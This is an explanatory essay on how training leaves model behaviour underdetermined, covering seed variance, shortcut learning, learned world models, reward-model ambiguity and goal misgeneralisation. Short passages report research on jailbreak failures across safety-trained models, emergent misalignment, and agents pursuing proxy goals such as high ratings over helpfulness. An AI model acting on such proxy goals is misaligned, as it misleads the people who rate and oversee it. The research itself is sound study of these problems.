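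No run scored above 4 percent on passive sentences. All of them tended to conclude from "the student was stopped by the doctor" that the student stopped the doctor. Comparing seeds would have revealed almost no disagreement on these sentences, although the error was as bad as any in the experiment. The training data did little to teach the models the difference, and whatever made them favour the overlap rule did so in every run.

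McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss surface has many local minima that attract the models about equally, so that small accidents decide where a run ends. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, tested this idea on the same 100 runs. They took pairs of models and gradually changed the weights of one into those of the other, following

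θ(α) = αθ(A) + (1 − α)θ(B)

as α went from 0 to 1. If the loss stays low all the way, the two models lie in the same basin of the loss surface. A rise in the middle means that a barrier separates them.

The runs that did best on the word-overlap sentences were connected to each other, and so were the runs that did worst, but a barrier usually separated the two groups. Sorting all the runs by these barriers produced two clusters. Models in the smaller cluster treated a sentence largely as an unordered set of words. Models in the larger one used grammatical structure but tended to follow a different faulty rule, which treats any complete clause inside the first sentence as true. Under that rule, "if the artist slept, the actor ran" implies that the artist slept.

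The sharpness of a model's minimum was a poor predictor of which rule it had learned, and the basin it was in was a much better one. A local ensemble, for instance, would miss a different rule on the far side of a barrier. Longer training did not reliably bring the runs together. In a similar experiment on recognising paraphrases, some models near the edge of the worse cluster moved towards the better one, while those near its centre became more firmly separated. Scores on the ordinary test differed somewhat between the two inference clusters, so the loss may have weakly favoured one of them, but not enough to move a run out of its basin.

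### Repeated runs of newer language models

These results date from 2019 to 2022 and concern models much smaller than current ones, most of them trained for a single task. Pretraining on a very wide range of text could make models with equal scores behave more alike, because it would cover more of the cases where different rules give different answers. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports this for some behaviours.

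van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, studied 50 pretraining runs, ten at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Average accuracy on multiple-choice tests was generally consistent between seeds of the same size. The exceptions were two of the largest models, whose loss had also jumped suddenly during training. Individual answers agreed less well. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, and found about 0.5 at the end of training. On a four-option test where all options are equally popular, that corresponds to the same answer on about 62 percent of questions.

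Models with the same average score can disagree on most items. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) gives the example of two fine-tuned models that both score 60 percent, though their predictions overlap on only 20 percent of the items.

*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the probabilities that models from the same collection gave to every possible next token. Early in training, the models mostly reproduced overall word frequencies, and their predictions were very similar. Their predictions diverged sharply when they began to use context, even though each model's loss kept falling. Later, the larger models slowly became more similar again, but the smallest did not.

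This convergence was uneven, as the previous section's arithmetic would suggest. Predictions of common words and of grammatical words such as "the" became similar across seeds, but predictions of rare tokens ended further apart than before training, when every model gave all tokens nearly equal probability. Some of this divergence must come from the models' small size.

Larger models are also more consistent in whether they learn certain skills. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave the same family of models a task that required them to repeat an earlier pattern. Some of the smaller models never learned it, depending on the seed, but all ten models learned it at each of the two larger sizes, 160 million and 410 million parameters.

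Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found something similar in Qwen2.5 models. To imitate independent training runs with less compute, they replaced the final layers with random weights 80 times and trained each version on news text mixed with 10 percent multiple-choice questions. The models with half a billion parameters split into a group that hardly ever gave a valid answer and a group that did at least as well as guessing. All the models with 1.5 billion parameters did about as well as guessing or better.

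Their grammar experiment had a different outcome. Small models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted both of two rules. One rule moves the main auxiliary verb, so that "the dog that can swim does bark" becomes "does the dog that can swim bark?" The other moves the first auxiliary and produces "can the dog that swim does bark?" Most of the other training sentences had structures that favoured the first rule. Models with three layers applied neither rule consistently and clustered around 70 percent on a test that separated the two. With six layers, most models scored 100 percent, but some scored 0. The extra layers made each model more consistent, but different models learned different rules.

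When a skill improves prediction on common text, training pushes all sufficiently large models toward the same behaviour. But if two rules fit the examples equally well, making the models larger doesn't push them toward the same rule, though it may change which rule is easier to learn.

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested dispositions directly in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They gave 150 one-billion-parameter models the same safety training and compared which harmful requests each model failed to refuse. The pattern of failures correlated at 0.984 between models from the same pretraining run, 0.811 when the pretraining seed differed, and 0.779 when the data differed too. Most of the pattern was common to all the models, but much of the variation between them came from accidents of pretraining that the safety training had not removed.

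At a larger scale, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports three fine-tuning runs, differing only in seed, of a 35-billion-parameter model learning to reason in Greek. The average score ranged from 68.7 to 76.4, and the share of responses without the requested answer line ranged from 3 to 41 percent. All three runs always reasoned in Greek, and their reasoning hardly varied in length. Fine-tuning seems to have constrained the language more tightly than the answer format. The variation in scores was larger than the effect of any tested change to the data or training recipe. But three runs give only a very rough estimate of that variation, a standard deviation of 4.4 points with a 95 percent interval from 2.3 to 27.7.

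Other recent work finds less variation. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compared three seeds across 34 grammatical phenomena and 96 training configurations. The median gap between the best and worst seed was 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, and gaps tended to be larger where average accuracy was low. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) trained models with 3 billion parameters on artificial data before ordinary text. The artificial data's effect on each category of practical task had the same direction in all three seeds, but its effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points.

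None of this evidence measures how much the largest current models would change if their developers repeated pretraining. Pretraining is so expensive that outsiders rarely see a second run. Among the earlier collections that van der Wal and colleagues list, the largest models had 7 billion parameters, and those ten runs were never released. It is reasonable to extrapolate the general pattern from models of this size, but not the amount of variation.

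Training may also produce bad behaviour more consistently than this suggests. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as giving bad advice on one subject, sometimes makes it misaligned on unrelated questions too, which is called emergent misalignment. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) describes an attempt to reach different solutions by varying the learning schedule in one such case. No strong run was better aligned in general at a similar or lower training loss. Better-aligned solutions of this kind may not exist, or the usual training methods may seldom find them, just as no run of BERT found the right rule for passives.

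A single misalignment score could also hide differences in behaviour. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tracked eight kinds of bad behaviour in 8 models and 13 fine-tuning datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates could show very different mixes of these behaviours. They compared different models and datasets, not repeated runs, so their result doesn't show how much the random seed contributes.

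### Whether the spread matters in use

One could object that researchers find large spreads because they look for them with strange tests. People seldom ask a model whether the lawyer visited the doctor, and a model that fails on such sentences may still be useful. Some of the measured variation is also noise from the tests. Van der Wal and colleagues saw large differences between seeds on tests of gender bias, but they think these reflect the tests' poor reliability more than real differences in bias.

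*On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) separates real differences between training runs from differences due to the choice of test examples by fine-tuning each of two BERT models 1,000 times. For the smaller model, error rates on the test set had a standard deviation of 0.80 points. The estimated standard deviation on an unlimited supply of similar examples was only 0.21 points, so most of the variation came from the choice of test examples. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08 points, so nearly all of the variation reflected real differences between runs.

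Noise of this kind can't explain the results on swapped subjects and objects. Even on a test of only 100 sentences, independent random errors on each sentence would produce a standard deviation of at most 5 points, but McCoy and colleagues found 17. The groups that Juneja and colleagues found in the weights also matched particular rules, and random test errors would not produce that match.

The point about artificial sentences is stronger. A spread in stress-test scores matters more when similar cases are common and errors on them do more harm. In many products, sentences with swapped subjects and objects may be rare, and errors on them may do little harm. But an eye clinic could use a new camera often, and errors on its images could be serious. D'Amour and Heller compare their stress tests to the external validation that medical researchers already use before trusting a model in a new setting.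 Still, their medical models were research prototypes that had passed only the ordinary test. A careful developer would test the models with a new camera before using it, and might find that some of the existing runs already worked well.

Choosing the best of several training runs requires a test on which they differ. The BERT models' ordinary accuracy varied by only 1.2 points, so choosing by it would have given little assurance about how the chosen model handled the word-overlap sentences. Developers also tend to release one run to all their users. If that run's seed left it with a harmful disposition in some rare situation, every user who met that situation would be exposed to it, even if other runs would have behaved better.

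## Shortcuts and false world models behind correct predictions

All 100 BERT runs in the previous section misread passive sentences in the same way. The data allowed many other wrong rules, so something besides the loss must have led every run to this one. Machine-learning researchers use the term inductive bias for whatever makes a learning procedure reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. It often favours a rule that is easy to learn and happens to work on the training data, even if the rule has little to do with the task.

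### Shortcut learning

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, call such a rule a shortcut. In one of their examples, a small network learned to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network correctly labelled new pictures with the same layout. When the shapes swapped places, it still labelled them by position, so it labelled a star at the top left as a moon.

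A held-out test can't detect this error, because the held-out pictures contain the same coincidence. A network with a shortcut fails only on pictures that lack the coincidence, unlike an ordinary overfitted network, which has merely memorized its training pictures and fails on any new one.

A network's design partly determines which rules are easy for it to learn. In the example, each pixel was a separate input, so the network could use a shape's position directly, but the same shape in a new place was a different set of inputs. A convolutional network applies the same small detectors across the whole picture, which makes position harder to use.

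Photographs contain similar coincidences. Most photographs of cows also show grass, and a network that has learned to look for grass may miss a cow on a beach. A large collection will include a few cows on beaches, so training penalises this error, though perhaps only slightly. The stars and moons data contained no such exceptions, so training did not penalise the error at all. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) shows that a coincidence in a single pixel can mislead a network. One pixel was changed in each training photograph, in the same place and to the same colour throughout a class. Networks trained on these photographs were hardly better than untrained ones at classifying unaltered photographs.

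### Simplicity bias

A network could in principle use both the shortcut and the intended feature, which would protect it when one of them failed. Shah and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, tested whether networks do this. They built datasets in which several features each predicted the label, but some required a more complicated rule than others. A linear feature needs only one threshold to separate the two classes, while a "5-slab" feature needs four because its values fall into five bands that alternate between the classes.

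One dataset had a single linear feature and many 5-slabs. After training, the researchers shuffled the values of some features among the test examples, which broke those features' connection to the label. They then measured the network's AUC, the probability that it scores a random example of one class above a random example of the other. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Shuffling the linear feature reduced the AUC to 0.5, although every 5-slab still predicted the right answer. Shuffling all the 5-slabs at once left the AUC at 1.0, so the networks had relied on the linear feature alone. This happened in fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, and adding more complex features didn't change it. In another dataset, which had no linear feature, the networks relied on the only 5-slab and ignored several 7-slabs. Networks can therefore rely on a complex feature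 if it is simpler than the alternatives.

Shah and colleagues also joined pictures of handwritten digits to photographs of vehicles, so that either half was enough to identify the class. The networks again used the digit and ignored the vehicle.

The gradient explains part of this. An example's push on the right answer is proportional to one minus the probability that the network already gives that answer. Once a simple feature has raised the probability to 99.9 percent, the push is a thousandth of its maximum. A complex feature that takes longer to learn then gets almost no push, however well it would have predicted the label. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) gives a rigorous account of the bias toward simple features in such networks.

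But a simple feature rarely predicts a real label perfectly. If it is wrong for one example in 20, those examples keep producing large gradients, and the network can reduce its loss by learning more than that feature. Simplicity bias also often helps, because a simple rule that fits the data is often the right one. It is mainly a problem when the simple rule has so few exceptions in training that they barely affect the loss.

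### Shortcuts in language models

A language model can learn different rules for different instances of the same task. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from GPT-3. The model correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three attempts, but when it added three chickens, two ducks and four geese, it answered ten each time instead of nine. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake.

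In April 2025 they found a similar inconsistency in GPT-4o. The model could replace the first, third, fifth and seventh numbers in a list without touching the others. It failed all three times when the list was a sentence beginning "I am coming". After replacing "I" with "you" or "we", it also changed "am" to "are" or "were", although the instructions said to leave the other words alone. The model seems to have followed the usual form of an English sentence instead of the request. Three attempts at one sentence are weak evidence about the model in general, but the errors are informative because they made the sentence more grammatical.

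In larger tests, wording still affects newer models. *Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Dong and colleagues in which GPT-5's performance at following instructions fell by 18.3 percent after changes to the prompt that did not affect its meaning. This drop shows that the model's behaviour depends on the prompt's form, but it does not show which rule the model follows.

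A mixture of rules does not always produce errors. Kumar and colleagues describe earlier research on how a Claude model added 36 and 59. Part of the calculation resembled a rough estimate, in which something near 40 plus something near 50 gives something near 92. Other parts corrected the estimate, so the model still gave the right answer.

Evidence of shortcuts also tends to disappear as models improve. Sheppard and colleagues point out that known failures inevitably enter the training of later models. A model that now counts chickens correctly may have learned a general method of adding or another special rule for animals. To tell these apart, researchers need tasks where they know the correct underlying structure exactly.

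### The taxi model

A street map is a structure of this kind. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* whether a language model could learn the map of Manhattan from directions alone. They use "world model" to mean an internal account of the possible situations and how one leads to another, in this case the intersections and the streets between them.

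The researchers took pickup and drop-off points from records of real taxi rides and used a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence named an origin and a destination, then listed the turns as compass directions, such as north or southwest. The researchers trained separate models on three sets of routes. One set used the shortest path for each trip (2.9 million routes), another used shortest paths after random changes to the street lengths (31 million), and the last used random walks (91 million).

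The models did very well by ordinary measures. Almost 100 percent of their preferred next turns were legal. On new trips, 96 to 99 percent of their complete routes were valid, and 97 percent of the shortest-path model's routes were the shortest.

Vafa and colleagues use a variant of Connect Four to show why legal moves are weak evidence of a world model. Players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If the board has 1,000 rows, a program that picks columns at random, without keeping track of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions, because columns are rarely full.

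A better test compares different histories that lead to the same situation. If two routes reach the same intersection and have the same destination, the same continuations are legal after both. The compression score measures how well a model's predictions reflect this, and a perfect map would score 1. The researchers also tested detours. At each turn, with some probability, they replaced the model's choice with a random legal one, and checked whether the model could still complete a valid route.

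| Training routes | Compression score | Valid routes without detours | With 1% detours | With 10% detours | With 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 0.05 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The shortest-path routes in training averaged about 38 turns. At a detour rate of 1 percent, about a third of routes that long would include at least one replaced turn, which is close to the share that failed. A single unexpected turn therefore seems to have been enough to make most of the affected routes fail. Missing coverage in the training data would produce this result, because a taxi on a shortest path never has to recover from a wrong turn.

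Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by each model's routes. They fixed the intersections in their real positions and added streets that were not on the true map only when a generated route required them. The map from the random-walk model included streets labelled northwest that ran east, and streets that could exist only as flyovers above other streets. For comparison, they drew a map from correct routes in which they had corrupted random turns at the model's error rate. That map was much closer to the real one, so the model's errors were not just random slips.

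### A correct map that the model misreads

The taxi result became a well-known example of a false world model, but later work overturned part of it. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the internal activity of the random-walk model, the one behind the map with the impossible streets. They could identify the taxi's current intersection from this activity with at least 90 percent accuracy for 99.6 percent of intersections. They could also predict which intersection a legal turn would lead to, with 89.2 percent accuracy on intersections held out from the fitting.

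Even if a map can be read from the model's internal activity, the model might not use it to choose its moves. To test this, Beckmann and colleagues edited that activity so that it indicated a different intersection, one move from the destination. For 94 percent of the intersections they tested, the model's next move was correct for the new position in more than half of the trials. When the researchers removed the model's internal signal for the direction of the destination, the model still made legal turns but had great difficulty reaching distant places.

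The model had a good map but made illegal turns because it lost its place on it. The model represents more than 4,500 intersections in a space with far fewer dimensions, so their representations overlap. If the signal for the true position weakens, the signal for another intersection can become the strongest, and the model may then choose a turn that exists only there. This happened mostly on long rides that were still far from their destinations. Such situations made up 0.1 percent of the training data but 5.4 percent of the test that had produced the strange map. Strengthening the signal for the correct position raised the share of rides without an illegal turn from 91.5 to 97.3 percent.

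The earlier check with corrupted routes was misleading because it ruled out only slips spread evenly over all turns, while these findings show that the actual slips were concentrated in particular situations. Under the definition of belief used here, the random-walk model doesn't believe in the impossible streets, because its predictions aren't consistently what they would be if those streets were real.

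In the two models trained on shortest paths, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7 percent and 17.1 percent of intersections, though both models had a working sense of direction. The original conclusion still looks right for these models. They gave nearly perfect directions with a poor map because their training routes rarely required a better one. Random walks took many more routes through the same city, and the random-walk model also had far more data. Model size can't explain the difference, because one of the shortest-path models was just as large.

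### Planetary orbits

Physics is a harder test because the same observations can support different kinds of explanation. Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later derived them from a force that also explains falling objects and tides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked which kind of knowledge a model acquires by predicting orbits.

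They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a model with 109 million parameters on the planets' successive positions, 20 billion tokens in all. Its predictions for new solar systems explained more than 99.99 percent of the variation in position. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on small amounts of data about a different quantity, the gravitational force on each planet. In Newton's law, this force is

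F = G · m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The reasoning behind the test is that a model which already represents masses and distances should need only a few examples to learn a simple function of them.

The model predicted the forces in our solar system badly after seeing 1 percent of them. In a larger version with 10,000 solar systems, Vafa and colleagues summarised the model's predictions using symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. They ran the search on five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and three of the five didn't include distance at all. When they gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time.

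Symbolic regression returns a formula even for predictions that follow no simple law, and small changes in poor predictions can change the formula completely. The odd formulas therefore don't show that the network contains five theories of gravity. The experiment does show that the model couldn't easily use what it had learned about orbits to compute forces. But a model can predict orbits without computing forces, as Kepler did, so the loss had never required the model to compute them.

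Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the model received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token. The model began with no information about which bins were neighbours, and even after training, its representation of the bins captured only about 86 percent of the variation in their true positions. The model could hardly have calculated forces without accurate distances.

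Liu and colleagues then trained models on the coordinates themselves, in a simplified setting with one planet around a fixed sun, and varied how many past positions each model could see. With 100 positions, the internal activity encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.998, and the force less well, at about 0.9. With only two positions, the result reversed: the force reached about 0.999 and the shape of the ellipse about 0.9. Two positions are enough for Newton's method because, over a short interval Δt,

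r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

where r is now the planet's position and a is its acceleration, which the force determines.

The models that saw more positions also predicted orbits more accurately, because fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to noise. In this setting, Kepler's description gave a lower loss than Newton's. It would be unfair to call it a false world model, because it is true within its scope. It would fail only on problems such as a rocket firing its engine, where the path is no longer an ellipse but Newton's law of force still holds.

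### Enough of the board to play

The board game Othello shows more clearly how a model can learn only as much as its training requires. Vafa and colleagues took models that had learned to predict moves and fine-tuned them to report the whole board. The reported boards often contained errors, but their legal moves frequently matched those on the real boards, so the models had recovered enough of the position to play a legal next move.

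The models showed the same tendency when given new tasks. They treated two different boards more alike if the boards allowed the same next moves. Training on next moves naturally leads to this, since confusing two such boards doesn't make the model's predictions worse at that point in the game. But it can hurt performance on a task that depends on the rest of the board, such as determining which player has more pieces.

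Beckmann and colleagues found similar grouping in the taxi model, which represented intersections with the same legal turns similarly. This was partly beneficial, because if the model confused two such intersections, its next turn was usually still legal, and it could often recover its location from its own estimates of where it had just been. The grouping appeared early in training and partly remained after the model had learned to tell the intersections apart. A model may therefore pass through a stage where it represents only what it needs for the next prediction, and whether it learns to represent more depends on what later predictions require.

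### Same output, different internals

Two networks can produce the same outputs and be organised very differently. Kumar and colleagues studied this with networks from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A small network drew each picture by turning the coordinates of every pixel into a colour. Visitors chose which pictures would have offspring, and an evolutionary algorithm mutated the networks behind those pictures to produce new ones.

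The researchers took a network that drew a skull and trained a second network, with the same structure but random initial weights, to copy the picture by gradient descent. The second network's picture was nearly identical. Because the only inputs are pixel coordinates, each neuron's activity can also be drawn as a picture. These pictures looked nothing alike in the two networks. In the original, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers, and later layers reused it for both sides of the face. The second network built the two sides from irregular patches, which became symmetrical only at the output.

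Changing a single weight in the original sometimes opened the mouth or closed an eye, but in the copy every such change distorted the skull in a meaningless way. Kumar and colleagues call the copy's organisation a fractured entangled representation, meaning that the network represents one regularity several times in separate pieces and that unrelated features interfere with one another. They suggest that large language models may have the same problem, and cite the errors in counting and word replacement as possible signs.

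The comparison is less even than it looks. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) explains that Picbreeder favoured networks whose mutations produced varied and appealing pictures, so visitors were in effect selecting for how the pictures changed when the weights changed. Gradient descent on a single picture does not select for this, so the copy's poor performance is not surprising.

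Other replies dispute how general the result is. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that gradient descent can find well-organised solutions to the same kind of picture, but only within a narrow range of network depths and connection patterns. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) argues that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, do separate the independent parts of their data, which saves a lot of space. If the data come from five independent processes and the model needs three probabilities to describe each one, a joint description has 3⁵ = 243 dimensions. Separate descriptions need only 5 × 2 = 10, because each set of three probabilities sums to one, so two determine the third. When the parts of a problem are independent, limited capacity may therefore encourage good organisation even though the loss doesn't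 require it.

Sheppard and colleagues, who include two of the original researchers, asked whether changing the training objective could produce better organisation. They trained a small second network to compress the first network's internal activity, and penalised the first network when its activity was hard to compress. They tested this on division modulo 97, a set of 9,312 arithmetic problems, using half for training. Networks often memorise the training half of such problems long before they can solve the rest, a delayed success called grokking.

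With neither weight decay nor the new penalty, the networks took a median of 1,255,000 steps to solve 99 percent of the held-out problems. Weight decay alone reduced this to 98,000, and the fastest version of the penalty, combined with weight decay, reduced it to 8,000. In the weight-decay run described in detail, the network fit the half of the problems used for training within 1,000 steps, so for most of the run the training score would have been nearly the same for a memorized table as for a general rule. Weight decay and the penalty influenced which one the network ended up with. The penalty has worked only in small networks so far, and some versions of it prevented networks from learning the general rule in the time allowed.

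Sheppard and colleagues also note regular internal structures in large language models, such as those for days of the week and colours. They suggest that models may organise well-covered subjects more cleanly than sparsely covered ones. This seems plausible because the taxi model's map depended closely on its training routes, but nobody has yet measured it across the subjects a large model has learned.

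Unlike the taxi and Othello results, the skull experiment leaves no untested inputs on which the copy could be wrong, because a picture of the skull shows the network's output for every possible input. The copy's poor organisation could matter only if somebody changed its weights, for instance by training it further. A language model's training data cover a tiny part of its possible inputs, so poor organisation in the model could cause errors without any further training.

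### When different models make the same mistake

If the loss left errors entirely to chance, models from different developers should make different ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a job-application screening task. On one of the leaderboards, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Random choices among three wrong options would agree a third of the time.

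Some of this agreement is unsurprising because many of the models have a common origin. The list of models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share them, includes many modified versions of the same few originals, among them several variants of Qwen2.5. These started from the same weights, so they would share mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that models with the same developer or architecture had more similar errors. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and architectures differed.

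The test questions may also contribute. Question writers choose wrong options that look tempting, and if one of three wrong options accounts for three quarters of the mistakes, two models that both answer wrongly will pick the same option 59 percent of the time, even if they choose independently. An incorrect answer key would have a similar effect, because good models would agree on the right answer and the test would count it as a shared error. Mistakes in the key matter more for accurate models, because they make fewer real errors.

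Even so, a wrong option that many different models choose must have something in common with what they learned. Their developers use much of the same public text, and nearly all of them train transformers to predict the next token. The shared text can teach every model the same misconception, and similar inductive biases can lead them to the same shortcut where the text is consistent with more than one. The leaderboard results don't separate these two causes. The failures of the safety-trained models in the previous section remained strongly correlated when both the seed and the pretraining data differed, which suggests that inductive bias, or at least the shared safety training, plays some role.

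Shared errors make it harder to use one model to check another. If a developer uses a second model to grade the first, the grader marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer. Taking the majority answer from ten models doesn't help either when most of them have learned the same shortcut.

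## Goals and values that the reward cannot tell apart

Training can leave open a model's goals as well as how it reaches its answers, because the reward depends only on what the model does. An assistant whose goal is to help people behaves the same as one whose goal is to get high ratings from them, as long as the most helpful answers get the highest ratings.

### Different rewards, same best behaviour

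Reward learning infers a reward function that would explain good behaviour or people's comparisons. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out how much ambiguity about the reward remains with unlimited data. Often many reward functions fit the data perfectly, and more data of the same kind can't narrow them down.

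Take a world with two places, home and the office. An agent starts at home, and at each step it either stays where it is or moves to the other place. Each step's delay multiplies the value of a reward by 0.9. Here are two possible rewards:

| Step | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 |
| Go to the office | 1 | 10 |
| Stay at the office | 1 | 0 |
| Go home | 0 | −10 |

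The first pays for being at the office and the second for arriving there. Under both, the best behaviour is to go to the office and stay. This earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 from the first reward, and 10 straight away from the second. The totals also agree for every other way of behaving, because the second reward comes from the first by a change called potential shaping:

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

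Here s is the current state, a is the action, s′ is the next state and γ is the factor of 0.9. Φ gives each state a number, 0 for home and 10 for the office. Each step subtracts what Φ added at the step before, so its total contribution depends only on where the agent starts.

This ambiguity is harmless, because potential shaping never changes which behaviour is best, even if the connections between places change. Other ambiguities can do harm. For example, a third reward might match the first at home and at the office but give 100 for every step at the beach. If the training world has no beach, nothing the agent does in training can distinguish the two rewards.

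Much smaller changes can cause the same problem. Suppose the bus to the office always arrives during training, but after training it sometimes breaks down and leaves the agent at home. The training data never showed that outcome, so a learned reward could give it any value, including one high enough that the agent might ride the bus for the chance of a breakdown. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for many common kinds of data, a reward can fit the training world perfectly and still assign any value to each action whose results have changed. The proof assumes that rewards may depend on an action's outcome, and it shows only that such rewards fit the data. Which reward a system learns depends on its inductive bias.

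The kind of data matters too. If someone always prefers a win to a draw and a draw to a loss, we still don't know whether they would give up a certain draw for an even chance of winning or losing. A person who sometimes makes mistakes can reveal more if the mistakes are more common when two outcomes are close in value, because the error rate then shows how close they are. This works only if researchers know exactly how the errors arise, which they rarely do.

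The problem remains even when every label is correct. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers a model that learns from an engineer whose labels are always right. The model might learn to predict the correct label or to predict what the engineer would say. Both policies are optimal in training, but they give different answers about adversarial code that the engineer would misjudge.

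### Reward models that disagree on new answers

Language-model developers often learn the reward from people's choices between pairs of answers. In the usual formula, the probability that a person prefers answer y₂ to answer y₁ for a prompt x is

σ(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁))

where r is the reward model's score and σ turns any number into a probability. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to one prompt changes nothing, which is another harmless ambiguity.

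Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, looked for ambiguities that do affect which answers a reward model favours. They pretrained the language model T5 five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times on the same data, producing 25 reward models for each size and task. On the Reddit summary task, the largest models agreed with the human choice 71.4 percent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 percentage points.

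Each model then picked its top-ranked summary from 16 new summaries of the same post. Pairs of the largest models picked the same one 57 percent of the time when they shared a pretraining run and 40 percent when they didn't. With 64 summaries, the figures fell to 43 and 26 percent.

It may not matter that the reward models pick different summaries, since several of the 64 may be equally good. The scores better show how much the disagreement matters. A random summary scored 0.67 on average, while the summary a reward model scored highest out of 64 got 2.88 from that model. Reward models from other pretraining runs gave the same summaries 2.35, which confirms about three quarters of the apparent improvement. The disagreement grew when the researchers trained a language model to get high scores from one reward model, because the language model's answers became less like those in the comparison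 data.

When a single reward model chose the best of 64 summaries, a larger reward model scored its choice above the original language model's summary 85.3 percent of the time. Averaging the scores of five reward models from different pretraining runs raised this to 90 percent. But averaging can't remove a mistake that all five models make. In a test on helpful conversation, about 8 percent of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data were lists. After training against the averaged score, about half of the language model's answers were lists.

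Pretraining has a large effect on reward models, which suggests that they get some of their values from it. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data, starting from different language models. When a prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, the model built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and the one built on Meta's Llama gave its highest scores to versions of "Freedom".

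Christian and colleagues then trained their own pairs of models with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two models on words about relationships and words about personal achievement narrowed early in training, then held steady. Removing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more, and even then both models still differed from one built on Qwen. The differences probably persisted because few of the comparisons depended on whether love matters more than freedom, so training put little pressure on the models to change their pretrained preferences. These tests used single-word answers, so they don't show how much the gap would matter in longer conversations.

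### The coin at the end of the level

Developers can know the exact reward and still not know what goal an agent will learn from it. In the video game CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 generated levels. The coin was the only source of reward, and it always lay at the right-hand end. The goals of getting the coin and running to the right therefore earned the same reward, as in Carlsmith's gold-coin example.

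The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. In this kind of failure, called goal misgeneralisation, an agent's abilities carry over to a new situation but the intended goal doesn't.

Success rates alone can hide the failure, because an agent on its way to the end often runs into the coin. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that in a later version of the experiment, the standard agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of levels, compared with 55.50 percent for a baseline that ignored coins. The standard agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at staying alive.

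Langosco and colleagues found that agents pursued the coin much more reliably when just 2 percent of training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents learned to find coins anywhere after training with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level. Varying the location helped less in a maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues. A simulated mouse that always found its cheese in the top right corner learned to go to the corner. When the researchers scattered the cheese over a wider area around the corner, the mouse kept using location as a guide until the area was quite large, even though this reduced its reward.

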